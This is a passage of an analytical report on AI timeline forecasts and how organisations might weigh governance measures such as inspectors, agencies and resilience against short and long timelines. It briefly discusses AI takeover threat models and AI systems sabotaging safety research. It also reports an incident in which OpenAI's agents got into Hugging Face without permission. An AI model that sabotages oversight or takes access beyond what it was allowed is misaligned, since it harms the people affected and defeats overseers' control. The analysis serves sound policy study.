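Loss also tracks overall ability poorly. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that it hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although OpenAI's models improved a great deal over those almost three years through later stages of training. Kaplan (2026), who published Anthropic's loss curve in reply, notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches models to solve problems and write code. Loss can therefore fall sharply without an equally sharp rise in what models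 can do. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), two broader capability indexes show no such break, which METR tentatively attributes to differences in how well models use additional output. The record is strong evidence that OpenAI got better at pretraining in 2026, but it gives little indication of how much of the improvement came from AI.

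### How one group's forecast moved

The AI Futures Project publishes its revisions, so its forecasts are unusually easy to follow.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2027 the most likely year for the events of *AI 2027*, median later | same |
| Start of 2026 | automated coder in late 2029 | automated coder in early 2032 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |
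| November 2026 | superhuman AI researcher likely in 2027 | same |

In February 2026 the group graded its scenario. It had predicted that AI would score 85 percent on a standard programming benchmark by mid-2025, but the actual score was 74.5 percent. OpenAI's revenue slightly exceeded the forecast. If progress ran at 65 percent of the predicted pace, the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo changed that to mid-2028 to mid-2030 after allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff.

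The April revision depended mainly on METR's measurements of the length of programming tasks that AI can complete. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) shortened the estimates of how long this length takes to double from 5.5 months to 4 or 4.5. Kokotajlo also cut the task length that he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one. He made this change because one new model had impressed him, and it was a judgement that no measurement could settle.

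In August the group added two methods, one of which extrapolates revenue. An apparent acceleration in revenue can mislead. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd found that frontier companies' combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. But OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic's share of it increased.

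The group's preferred method starts from how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo's central estimates were that the speed-up was a factor of 2 in August 2026, that an automated coder would require a factor of 20, and that the excess over 1 would double every five months. The excess would have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in May 2028. If the current speed-up were only 1.04, which Kokotajlo regarded as roughly the lowest plausible value, the date would move to 2030.

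METR's report then surprised the whole group. Even in Kokotajlo's model forecast, the most aggressive of the three, the chance that AI would speed up progress by 1.7 times or more in November was less than 4 percent. Lifland and colleagues have no firm explanation yet, but the starting point was probably part of the problem. With Kokotajlo's August figures, the speed-up for programmers would have reached about 2.5 by November. Even if that applied to all research work, software progress would have been only about 1.6 times as fast under Cotra's square rule, and overall progress would have sped up by less.

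For the new forecast, the group used several methods, with these dates for a superhuman AI researcher:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report | mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's automation figures | late 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up gained per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
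| Keep only the runs of the old model that match a speed-up of 1.7 | February 2027 |

The agreement is less impressive than it looks because the methods rely heavily on data about one company, much of it supplied by that company. The February date also comes from a model that had just failed badly. When the group also required the model to match a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the date moved later.

### Other forecasters

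In Multiplier, Levin reports later dates from Greenblatt, who gives a 25 percent chance of fully automated AI research by September 2028 and a 50 percent chance by March 2031. Levin does not mention the METR report, and Greenblatt may have changed these estimates since.

*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, who used to argue for a gradual takeoff, now expects very rapid progress and thinks AIs could take over within six to twelve months. An organisation cannot enter this warning in a table as it stands, because it gives no probability, but a leading gradualist's change of mind does carry some weight.

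Mowshowitz puts the probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent, and would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He rejects plans that need more time than 2027 allows and plans that fail if the crucial events come later.

The objections from nostalgebraist and gw concern the cause of the recent acceleration, and early automation remains possible even if both are right. Someone who accepts both objections would have little reason to move far from forecasts made before November. Lifland's August forecast is a reasonable proxy for those forecasts. Its median for the automated coder is 2030, with a 10% chance that it won't arrive until after October 2070.

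### Using forecasts like these

Strong evidence should move a forecast, so a large revision is not in itself a fault. Repeated revisions in the same direction are more worrying. Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder moved earlier in both April and August 2026, before a larger change in November. Forecasters who can predict the direction of their next revision should make it now, and Mowshowitz thinks many people ignored months of warnings from the companies. The opposite mistake is to assume that a run of revisions will continue. A practical safeguard is to shift the whole distribution eighteen months in each direction and check whether either shift changes the choice of governance measures.

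Companies have reasons both to overstate and to understate their progress. Fast progress attracts investors, but a high figure can also bring a company's own safety commitments into force. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic called a factor of 2 plausible in the private version, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early warning threshold. It would therefore be a mistake to dismiss every company figure as hype. A legislature could also demand the evidence, and Mowshowitz endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic.

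Much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also warn that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. Better benchmarks may not soon settle whether gains on checkable tasks extend to choosing research directions. An organisation can write one forecast assuming they do and another assuming they don't, then weight each by how likely it thinks that assumption is.

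### Two contrasting distributions

The two illustrative forecasts below give dates for a superhuman AI researcher if nobody deliberately slows down. The early forecast follows the AI Futures Project's November view and assumes the gains carry over to research judgement. The late forecast assumes they carry over slowly and is somewhat later than Greenblatt's.

| Arrival | Early forecast | Rapid takeoff if so | Late forecast | Rapid takeoff if so |
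|---|---|---|---|---|
| By end of 2027 | 55% | 60% | 8% | 40% |
| 2028 | 20% | 50% | 12% | 40% |
| 2029–2030 | 10% | 40% | 15% | 30% |
| 2031–2035 | 8% | 30% | 25% | 25% |
| After 2035 or never | 7% | 30% (if it arrives) | 40% | 20% (if it arrives) |

Short timelines have a probability of 75 percent in the early forecast and 20 percent in the late one. Multiplying across each of the top two rows and adding the products gives the chance of arrival by the end of 2028 followed by a rapid takeoff, which is 43 percent in the early forecast and 8 percent in the late one. If the chance of a single clear leader is again 50 percent, the probability of the full scenario is 21.5 percent and 4 percent, respectively.

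In the earlier example, inspectors at the leading company were worth more than a permanent agency if the full scenario had a probability above one in nine, or 11 percent. An organisation would therefore choose the inspectors if it relied on the early forecast, and the agency if it relied on the late one. If it gave the two forecasts equal weight, it would get about 13 percent, which is just high enough to choose the inspectors.

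It can also decide now what evidence would change that choice. Suppose it thinks Anthropic's AI-led share of research has a 90 percent chance of passing half by June 2027 if the early forecast is right, and a 40 percent chance if the late one is. If the share passes half by then and outside evaluators confirm it, the weight on the early forecast rises from 50 to 69 percent, and the probability of the full scenario rises to about 16 percent. If the share does not pass half, the weight falls to 14 percent, the probability of the full scenario falls to about 6.5 percent, and the agency becomes the better choice.

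## How to compare what an action can change on short and long timelines

The 11 percent threshold for preferring inspectors to an agency depends on invented effect sizes. If the inspectors would cut the chance of a disaster by 4 points instead of 8, the threshold rises to 20 percent, and an organisation that gives the full scenario 13 percent should choose the agency. Two organisations with the same forecast can therefore rank the same measures differently, and a better forecast will not settle their disagreement because the ranking also depends on their estimates of leverage.

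Leverage depends on who is acting as well as on the scenario. A former nuclear inspector who could start inspecting AI companies next month has far more leverage in a 2027 takeoff than a first-year law student, though the student may have more in a 2037 takeoff.

*What timelines to act on*, by Delaney, lists four considerations in favour of shorter timelines and five in favour of longer ones, and finds it hard to say which side is stronger. The list is for people who work on AI safety, but most of it applies equally well to laws and agencies.

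### Arguments for giving short timelines extra weight

If AI takes over AI research in 2028, the people working on its risks today will be a large share of everyone who works on them before then. If that happens in 2040, governments and other funders will have had fourteen years to join them. The early scenario is more neglected, so one more person adds more there.

How much more an earlier staff-year is worth depends on how quickly returns diminish. Suppose that every doubling of total effort reduces the risk by the same amount. An extra staff-year is then worth a third as much once total effort has tripled. Forethought estimates that effective altruism, the movement that produced much of the AI safety field, has grown by 10 to 25 percent a year. If total effort grew at those rates, it would be about two to five times as large in 2035 as in 2028, so a staff-year that counts in 2028 would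 be worth about two to five times as much as one that counts in 2035.

A measure may also be neglected because it is hard to achieve. In *tlevin's Quick takes*, Trevor Levin of the foundation Coefficient Giving wrote in March 2025 that neglectedness is only a heuristic for tractability, and that people should look at tractability directly. A bill that nobody has drafted may be an overlooked opportunity, or it may be one that no legislator would sponsor. An adviser can usually find out which by asking a few legislators.

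People also disagree about which work is neglected. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that governments and academics do too little about AI arriving early, but that people who already work on AI risk hedge strongly against it and may even be betting on it. A commenter in the paper's forum discussion objected that almost no research on problems other than alignment (getting AI to pursue the goals its makers intend) addresses how to solve them on short timelines. Both could be right, since many people may be calling for urgent work while very few plans are finished. In that case, an organisation would add more by finishing a plan than by publishing another warning.

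An early takeoff is also easier to predict, because it would probably involve today's leading companies and techniques, and officials already in office. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, Ord (2014) called the difficulty of planning further ahead "nearsightedness". He thought specific research done decades early could easily be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, because it might address the wrong risk or duplicate what others would have done anyway.

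A law written today for 2040 has the same problem. It might define a powerful model by the amount of computation used to train it, which by 2040 may be a poor guide to what a model can do. The problem affects general-purpose resources such as money, political influence and skilled staff much less. An agency that can write its own technical rules may also keep most of its value when the technology changes, so the difficulty of predicting the technology is a stronger argument against detailed long-range rules than against long-range institutions.

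The argument from risk is harder to apply. Short timelines are probably more dangerous, since there is less time to prepare and takeoff is more likely to be rapid. Delaney points out that if disaster is unlikely overall, much of the danger may come from unusually early scenarios, so effort should go there. But someone who thinks disaster is very likely can argue that if things go well, it will probably be because AI came late, so effort should go to the later scenarios, where success is still possible.

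A simple model can favour work on either short or long timelines. Suppose the chance of disaster, p, falls along an S-shaped (logistic) curve as preparation increases. A small extra effort then reduces p in proportion to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 50 percent, 0.09 when it is 10 or 90 percent, and about 0.05 when it is 95 percent. If the risk is 50 percent on short timelines and 10 percent on long ones, the same effort reduces risk 2.8 times as much on short timelines. If the risks are 95 and 50 percent, it reduces risk about five times as much on long ones. The curve is only a convenient assumption, but it shows why an organisation deciding where to work has to estimate how risky short timelines are, and not only whether they are riskier than long ones.

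The last argument on this side is that work for a late takeoff can often wait. A team of ten might think takeoff is equally likely in two years and in eight. If it spends the first two years on the early scenario and takeoff doesn't come, it still has sixty staff-years for the late one. If it instead splits those two years evenly between the scenarios, the early one gets ten staff-years and the late one seventy. Focusing on the early scenario first therefore doubles the preparation for an early takeoff and reduces preparation for a late one by only a seventh. This assumes that the team stays together and that later work is as good as earlier work.

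### Arguments for giving longer timelines extra weight

Under the same assumption about doublings, if a funder's money grows as fast as the field, that growth exactly cancels the neglectedness argument. If the field triples, a dollar achieves a third as much, but the funder has three times as many dollars. Staff, however, cannot save a working year for 2035. They can only turn it into something that lasts, such as a skill or a new recruit.

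In 2014, Ord thought an hour spent on building a movement early could well produce a hundred hours of work later. He assumed that most of the risk from AI lay 25 to 35 years away. If the work grew by 25 percent a year, one hour would take about 21 years to become a hundred, and after two years it would be only about an hour and a half. Growth can also level off, and movements can break up or change their aims.

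Some work has to be done in sequence. A treaty needs negotiation, signature, ratification and a working inspectorate, and ten times as many diplomats would not finish it in a tenth of the time. In the team-of-ten example, work for the late takeoff can wait two years only if it then takes less than six. A treaty that takes seven years has to start now to be ready for the late takeoff, although there is a 50% chance that takeoff will come long before the treaty is ready. Ord was less certain of this consideration than of any other in his essay. The business examples he knew of suggested that sequential steps add a couple of years at most, but international agreements often take much longer than business projects.

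AI might shorten some of these sequences. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that even a hopelessly incomplete research agenda is useful on short timelines, because future AIs doing research could take it up. Without it, they would have to rely more on their own judgement about what to study. This could work for the technical parts of governance, such as a method for checking what a data centre is computing. It would help much less with ratification, where the delay comes from elected politicians and their voters.

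More time also gives a measure more chances to win political support. If a measure has a 20 percent chance of finding enough support in each two-year Congress, it has a 67 percent chance over five. Delaney suggests that people who think the Trump administration is unusually unlikely to accept AI safety regulation may find longer timelines more politically promising. According to *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), an account of an interview recorded in July, Ord thinks mass unemployment could make slowing AI popular with voters and make options available that look unavailable today.

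Opportunities to act can also disappear. Ord's essay describes a possible 2035 in which US export controls have pushed China into building a strong chip industry of its own, and people who warned about AI have lost credibility because nothing dramatic happened. A measure that depends on one friendly official or one company's goodwill is therefore risky to rely on in the 2030s. A draft bill that several kinds of government could adopt is a safer choice, but someone has to write it before the opportunity comes.

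### Levin's calculation

The earlier example of a master's degree used one part of a larger calculation. In Coefficient Giving's *Timelines to what?*, Levin starts with how important people's decisions about AI will be in each period. He prefers this to the date of a capability milestone because important decisions come both before and after any milestone. People have probably made some of them already, and if humanity survives the most dangerous period, it will still have to decide how to use what it has built. Greenblatt's estimates of when decisions will be important are therefore later than his forecasts of when research will be automated.

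Levin then multiplies each period's importance by the leverage of work aimed at it, and divides each result by the total to get that period's share. He uses a multiplier of three for work before 2029 and one third for work after 2036. The last columns of the table repeat the calculation with multipliers of 1.5 and two thirds.

| Period | Importance | Levin's leverage | Product | Share | Milder leverage | Product | Share |
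|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15 | 3 | 45 | 44% | 1.5 | 22.5 | 24% |
| 2029–2032 | 25 | 1 | 25 | 24% | 1 | 25 | 27% |
| 2033–2036 | 20 | 1 | 20 | 19% | 1 | 20 | 21% |
| After 2036 | 40 | 1/3 | 13.3 | 13% | 2/3 | 26.7 | 28% |

With Levin's multipliers, the years before 2029 matter more than any other period. With the milder multipliers, the years after 2036 matter most and the years before 2029 come third. An organisation that divided twelve staff-years according to these shares would aim 5.2 at the period before 2029 and 1.5 at the period after 2036 with Levin's multipliers, or 2.9 and 3.4 with the milder ones.

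There is very little evidence for the multipliers. Levin took them from the median answers to a slightly different question in an internal survey at Coefficient Giving in 2024, and he thinks the arguments for higher ratios are about as good as those for lower ones. If the last multiplier is the inverse of the first, the period before 2029 has the largest share whenever the first is above about 1.7, but more than half the total only if the first is above about 3.7. Someone who finds the argument for short timelines broadly convincing could easily choose a first multiplier above or below 1.7.

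The importance weights matter as much as the multipliers. Suppose an organisation responds to new evidence, such as METR's report on Anthropic, by doubling the importance of the period before 2029 to 30 percent and reducing the others in proportion. Even with the milder multipliers, that period's share is then 43 percent, almost the same as Levin's original result. His arithmetic is most useful for finding out whether two people disagree about dates or about leverage.

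### Preventing a takeover and improving what comes after

Both of Levin's factors leave out how good the future would be if the work succeeded. Forethought's note of January 2026, by William MacAskill and Mia Taylor, adds this. They start with AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from humanity, and distinguish two ways of having an impact:

takeover impact = reduction in takeover risk × value of the future without a takeover

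trajectory impact = increase in the value of the future without a takeover × chance of avoiding one

Inspectors who catch an AI sabotaging safety research have the first kind of impact, while a rule that stops a company's executives from using AI to seize power has the second.

To estimate the value of a future without a takeover, MacAskill and Taylor assume that nearly all of that value depends on reaching something close to the best possible future. They each estimate the chance of meeting four conditions if AI research is fully automated by 2027, 2035 or 2045. For each condition, they assume that the preceding ones hold.

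| Condition | Taylor: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 | MacAskill: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No group of under 20 people controls almost everything | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe, such as war or a pandemic | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| People with good enough values have power | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16.0% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| Those people reflect well and can bargain with others | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
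| Product | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.042 |

The note prints slightly different products for 2045, 0.14 for Taylor and 0.043 for MacAskill, but the factors multiply to the figures above.

If AI research is automated in 2027, Taylor gives the United States an 85 percent chance of a decisive advantage and China a 10 percent chance. She puts the risk of extreme concentration of power at about 22 percent if the United States gains the advantage and 50 percent if China does. The total risk is 0.85 × 0.22 + 0.10 × 0.50, or about 24 percent, which leaves 76 percent for her first entry. For 2045, she lowers the American risk to 7 percent but raises China's chance of the advantage to 50 percent, which cancels the gain. Both authors assume that the American lead shrinks with time, and their low values for 2045 depend heavily on this assumption.

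Dividing the 2035 product by the 2027 product gives 1.29 for Taylor and 1.54 for MacAskill. A measure that would cut takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario must therefore cut it by at least 1.29 or 1.54 points in the 2027 scenario to do as much good, which gives the break-even points of 29 and 54 percent. On the corrected figures, Taylor's estimates imply that work for 2045 would have to reduce risk by about 75 percent more than work for 2035, rather than the 93 percent given in the note.

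The break-even points compare only leverage, so they have to be combined with the probability of each scenario. The late forecast in the previous section gives an 8 percent chance of arrival by the end of 2027 and a 25 percent chance of arrival in 2031–2035. Someone who accepts it should favour the 2027 scenario only if the measure would reduce risk four or five times as much there as in the later one. On the early forecast, where those chances are 55 and 8 percent, about a fifth as much would be enough. The choice of forecast therefore changes the threshold far more than the choice between Taylor's 1.29 and MacAskill's 1.54.

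MacAskill and Taylor strongly doubt their own numbers. They first expected longer timelines to lead to a better future, changed their minds mainly because of China, and write that on another day they could easily have found the value highest on short timelines. Most of the gap between 2027 and 2035 comes from the last two conditions. With only the first two, the advantage of 2035 would shrink to 4 percent for Taylor and 6 percent for MacAskill. Taylor calls her entries for the last two "illegible guesses", and MacAskill was particularly unsure of the fourth. An organisation choosing between inspectors and an agency could reasonably treat the two futures as equally valuable and spend its time estimating how much each option would reduce risk.

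For trajectory impact, they tentatively favour timelines as long as 2045. Takeover is probably less likely then, because more people will have worked on preventing it and a slower takeoff leaves time to use weaker, trusted AI systems to check stronger ones. They also see a consideration in favour of short timelines, since today's models learn from human writing and may be unusually easy to align. Suppose the chance of avoiding a takeover is 60 percent on short timelines and 80 percent on long ones. A reform that improves the future by five points if there is no takeover then improves it by an expected three points on short timelines and four on long ones.

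That advantage is small enough that the details of a measure can reverse it. On Taylor's figures, the chance of an American decisive advantage followed by extreme concentration of power is 18.7 percent in the 2027 scenario (0.85 × 0.22) and 2.5 percent in the 2045 scenario (0.35 × 0.07). A rule that halved this risk would remove about nine percentage points in the 2027 scenario and one in the 2045 scenario. Even after allowing for a higher chance of AI takeover in 2027, the rule would be worth more than five times as much in that scenario. So a rule against seizing power with AI belongs with the short-timeline measures, even though it improves the future without preventing an AI takeover.

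### Staff, funders and students

MacAskill and Taylor find it plausible that researchers and policymakers who know the field well and can start immediately have the 30 to 50 percent advantage that short timelines require. There are few such people, and they can't save their time for later. Delaney says that policy work inside AI companies can matter on very short timelines and that US government policy matters on nearly all timelines. Policy in China and in middle powers matters more on medium and long ones. Being wrong about timelines therefore matters less for an adviser to a US legislator than for an adviser in Brazil.

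For funders, MacAskill and Taylor favour scenarios closer to 2035. They doubt that anyone could usefully spend tens of billions of dollars before 2028, because setting up organisations and training researchers takes time. A slower takeoff might also include a long period in which funders could hire safely controlled AI systems as capable as people, which would absorb far more money than human hiring can. This argument applies mainly to very large funders. Someone with a million dollars could pay the salaries of several people who are ready to start next month, so the case for focusing on short timelines is as good for that funder as for the people hired.

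Students and other newcomers have most of their influence ahead of them. Delaney thinks high-school students should focus on longer timelines even if they share the forecasts of people inside the leading companies. Levin's estimates came out against the master's degree, but he does not rule one out for everyone, because a degree is flexible and is valuable if the early scenarios do not happen. He is more sceptical of research aimed specifically at long timelines, because more people will work on the problem later and the researcher has to guess what the world will look like.

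### Ord and Greenblatt

In his essay, Ord recommends planning over the whole range of possible dates. He argues that well-informed people disagree too much for anyone to hold a narrow forecast, and that even forecasters known for short timelines have wide distributions. His own median for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80 percent interval from 3 to 100 years. He defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that doubles the pace of science and technology. He chose this milestone to estimate the date by which work must have had its effect.

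Ord warns officials not to use uncertainty as a reason to assume the most convenient date. If a mayor hears that the local volcano has a 20 percent chance of erupting next year, the mayor can't justify carrying on as usual by saying that experts also find it credible that it won't erupt. Waiting for the uncertainty to go away would also be a mistake, since only the crudest responses will be available by then. Ord therefore wants governments to do more about the possibility that AI arrives early.

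But he also thinks that people who work on AI risk underrate projects that take five years or more. He gives a 1 in 5 chance to transformative AI within five years, so a book that needs five years to have an effect keeps 80 percent of its expected value. In the July interview with Wiblin (2026), he said that a loss of 20 or even 50 percent hardly matters if a slow project would otherwise have 10 or 100 times the impact. He also said that a European alternative to American AI would be pointless on a two-year timeline but could be the most important project of all on a ten-year one.

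In the forum discussion of *Broad Timelines*, Ryan Greenblatt accepted that plans should cover a wide range of dates, but concluded that most people should still focus on short timelines. He thinks leverage is higher there because less will have changed by then, because most kinds of work can do more good in riskier worlds, and because people think better about events that are close and concrete. He also expects work aimed at short timelines to remain useful if AI comes late, and thinks work aimed at long timelines would transfer less well if AI comes early. He puts the chance that AI research is fully automated within five years at about 50%.

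How far apart they are depends on what slow projects can achieve. Suppose a slow project matures around the end of 2030 and is useless if AI arrives first, while an immediate measure works in either case. The table shows how many times as much as the immediate measure the slow project must achieve in late scenarios to be worth choosing. The last column assumes, as Levin does, that the immediate measure has three times as much leverage in early scenarios as in late ones.

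| Whose forecast | Chance that AI arrives first | Equal leverage | Threefold leverage early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | 20% | 1.25 | 1.75 |
| Late forecast | 35% | 1.5 | 2.6 |
| Greenblatt | 50% | 2 | 4 |
| Early forecast | 85% | 6.7 | 18 |

Ord's row differs from Greenblatt's partly because Ord is forecasting a more demanding milestone than the automation of AI research, which the other rows use. Even on Greenblatt's probabilities, a slow project only has to be four times as good as a fast one, and Ord thinks it is not uncommon for someone's best option to be several times better than the next best. On the early forecast, a slow project would need to be 18 times as good. A new research field or a binding treaty might be, but an ordinary five-year programme of policy reports almost certainly isn't.

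The claim about transfer deserves more suspicion than Greenblatt gives it. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Broad Timelines* argued that Anthropic and others have used the possibility of early AI to justify joining the frontier and pushing it forward, which does harm whether AI comes early or late. If takeoff doesn't happen, inspectors on a one-year contract do little damage, but a permanent emergency power over data centres could do a great deal. An organisation should therefore enter a negative effect, rather than zero, in the late scenarios for any measure that would be hard to reverse.

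Greenblatt says he has most sympathy for the counterargument that much of the work should go towards improving the future after a successful transition, and that this work has more leverage on longer timelines. He does not currently accept either claim, but is very uncertain.

By July, Ord had granted that work on short timelines has the special advantages of being more concrete, more neglected and aimed at the time when society is least prepared. He still rejected the advice that everyone should do it. He proposed that each person specialise so that the field as a whole covers every plausible timeline. On this view, someone who could build an institution over ten years should not give it up because AI might arrive first, and someone who can achieve something now should carry on.

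A small organisation is freer than a large one to concentrate on one timeline. With twelve staff-years, it can put everything into a single measure for 2027 or 2035, and its choice should depend partly on what others are already doing. If three other groups are drafting terms for inspectors at the leading company, a fourth draft adds little, even if an early takeoff is likely. A national government or a foundation that supplies much of the field's money has to fund measures for several periods itself, because its choices largely determine what everyone else works on.

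## Reasons not to let short timelines set priorities, and the replies

An organisation could accept every estimate of leverage above and still decide not to build its programme around short timelines. The effects of AI may spread slowly even if its abilities grow fast. The companies that predict a rapid takeoff also profit from the prediction. A campaign that relies on urgency can lead to bad laws and a damaged reputation.

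### Slow adoption

*AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed almost everything but took decades. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, restate the argument for a time of faster progress. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. For instance, AI may find promising drugs much sooner, but clinical trials will still take years.

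They conclude that resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, should become central to AI policy. A hospital that can treat patients while its computers are down is safer no matter which model attacks it or when. Resilience also protects against open-weight models and foreign developers, which inspectors at one American company cannot reach.

The best reply is that a rapid takeoff needs very little adoption to begin, because the company that builds the model can use it internally at once. Harm can also spread faster than benefits. A hospital has to buy a diagnostic system before it can benefit from it, whereas OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face without anyone there deciding to let them in. Adoption also isn't slow everywhere. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) find in *Load-Bearing* that AI is rapidly becoming integral to US critical infrastructure, faster than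 anyone can safeguard against the risks.

Kapoor and colleagues concede part of this. Their first research question is how to measure automated AI research, and they want early warning of it. But they question whether success on tasks with checkable answers carries over to open-ended research. Salvaggio describes an experiment from the summer of 2026 in which researchers gave AI agents the questions behind unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and asked the papers' human authors to grade the results. The agents managed the engineering, but persisted with obviously failing approaches and made poor use of feedback. This is more direct evidence about research ability than a benchmark score, but newer models will soon replace the ones tested, and Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the test regularly. An organisation that relies on the slow-adoption argument should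 watch those repeats closely.

The AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, replies in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that a self-improvement loop within two to ten years would make arguments about what AI can't do irrelevant. In a passage of *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 Asterisk essay written by people from both camps, Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. They expect it to fall short because they think AI must learn from use in the real world to become as capable as the best people, which takes time. Slow adoption is therefore a reason to expect less damage from a capable model, but it is little evidence of whether the loop will run inside a company.

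Even someone who rejects the argument may end up favouring resilience. If the full scenario has a 13 percent chance, as before, and inspectors would cut the risk by eight points in that scenario, their expected benefit is 1.04 points. A resilience programme that cut the risk by one point in every scenario would have an expected benefit of 1 point. If slow adoption halved the harm that the inspectors could prevent, their expected benefit would fall to 0.52 points and resilience would be clearly better.

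Kapoor and colleagues call resilience the most neglected defence, though it may be less neglected in funding than in ideas. Woollaston (2026) reports in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* that the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to resilience. Twelve staff-years at $200,000 each would add about one ten-thousandth of that sum. A small organisation would probably do more by influencing how others spend the money, or by drafting security rules that a grant cannot impose.

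### The companies' interest in the story

Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, argues that AI companies defend themselves by talking about harms that have not happened yet, and that this is a better defence than the one American cigarette companies used in 1953, when they answered evidence of harm by calling for more research. Before 2023, officials who spoke of AI risks meant documented problems such as discrimination. In March 2023, Elon Musk and others called for a moratorium on new language models, but none of the executives who signed kept to it. By September, Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, was repeating the industry's language about extinction and praising its voluntary rules. A few months later she pushed to weaken the EU's AI Act. The post *AGI Hype* lists subjects that lose attention this way,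 including intellectual property and algorithmic transparency.

The warnings do seem to be good for business. In *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* (Peck, 2026), an analyst at the rating agency S&P said investors didn't care about an AI apocalypse. Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence thought the danger could even help, because companies and governments would have to buy AI to defend themselves. But the investor Paul Kedrosky told Peck that some shareholders fear the warnings will lead the White House to take a stake in their company.

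Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, accepts that a profitable warning can still be true. Some of the people giving such warnings have also made sacrifices. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, saying that the companies were gambling with people's lives. *AI公司频频警告人类末日，真担忧还是另一种炫技？* (凤凰网, 2026) recounts a TechCrunch discussion in which the editor Anthony Ha gave Coxon credit for resigning. Ha was less impressed by an Anthropic alignment lead who put the risk of AI killing everyone within a decade at over 10 percent, since nobody could check how he got the number. Ha's colleague Sean O'Kane thought the attack on Hugging Face looked more like a company losing control of its models than like publicity.

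The forum post *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?* cites the industry's opposition to SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on the safety of the largest models, as evidence that the companies were not using fear to win regulation. But Kayser-Bril's theory would also explain that opposition, because a company that wanted to avoid rules would warn about the distant future in general terms and fight any specific bill. The opposition is therefore poor evidence about the companies' motives, but better evidence for judging individual measures. A company is unlikely to have invented a danger so that inspectors could switch off its best model, whereas a voluntary code that the companies drafted themselves deserves suspicion even if the danger is real.

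#### Attention to present harms

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set out the distraction argument step by step. It requires that talk of extinction has effects, such as more investment in AI, and that those effects draw attention away from present harms. Funding for generative AI did grow nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than talk of extinction. More investment could also pay for work on both present harms and extinction risk.

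Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested how headlines about AI affect public opinion in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about catastrophic risk, others read about present harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. The catastrophic headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe. In the second experiment, they also lowered ratings of the seriousness of present harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, but this result was borderline and did not recur in the larger third experiment. Participants in every group thought AI more likely to cause present harms than catastrophic ones.

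These results count against the idea that people can worry about only one thing. But they measure people's opinions just after they have read a few headlines. As *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out, they don't show what happens to funding or institutions' agendas. A legislative committee that has time for only one AI bill this session must choose, whatever voters think. An organisation that asks for that slot should subtract the value of the bill it would displace from the value of its own.

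AlgorithmWatch, where Kayser-Bril works, is more moderate than his article might suggest. It takes long-term risks seriously but rejects AGI as the sole focus. Ignoring the subject altogether would leave the groups that care most about discrimination or workers' rights with little say in how a law on advanced AI handles those issues. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* argues that the political left has largely ignored the subject and ceded the debate to the right.

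### Missed deadlines

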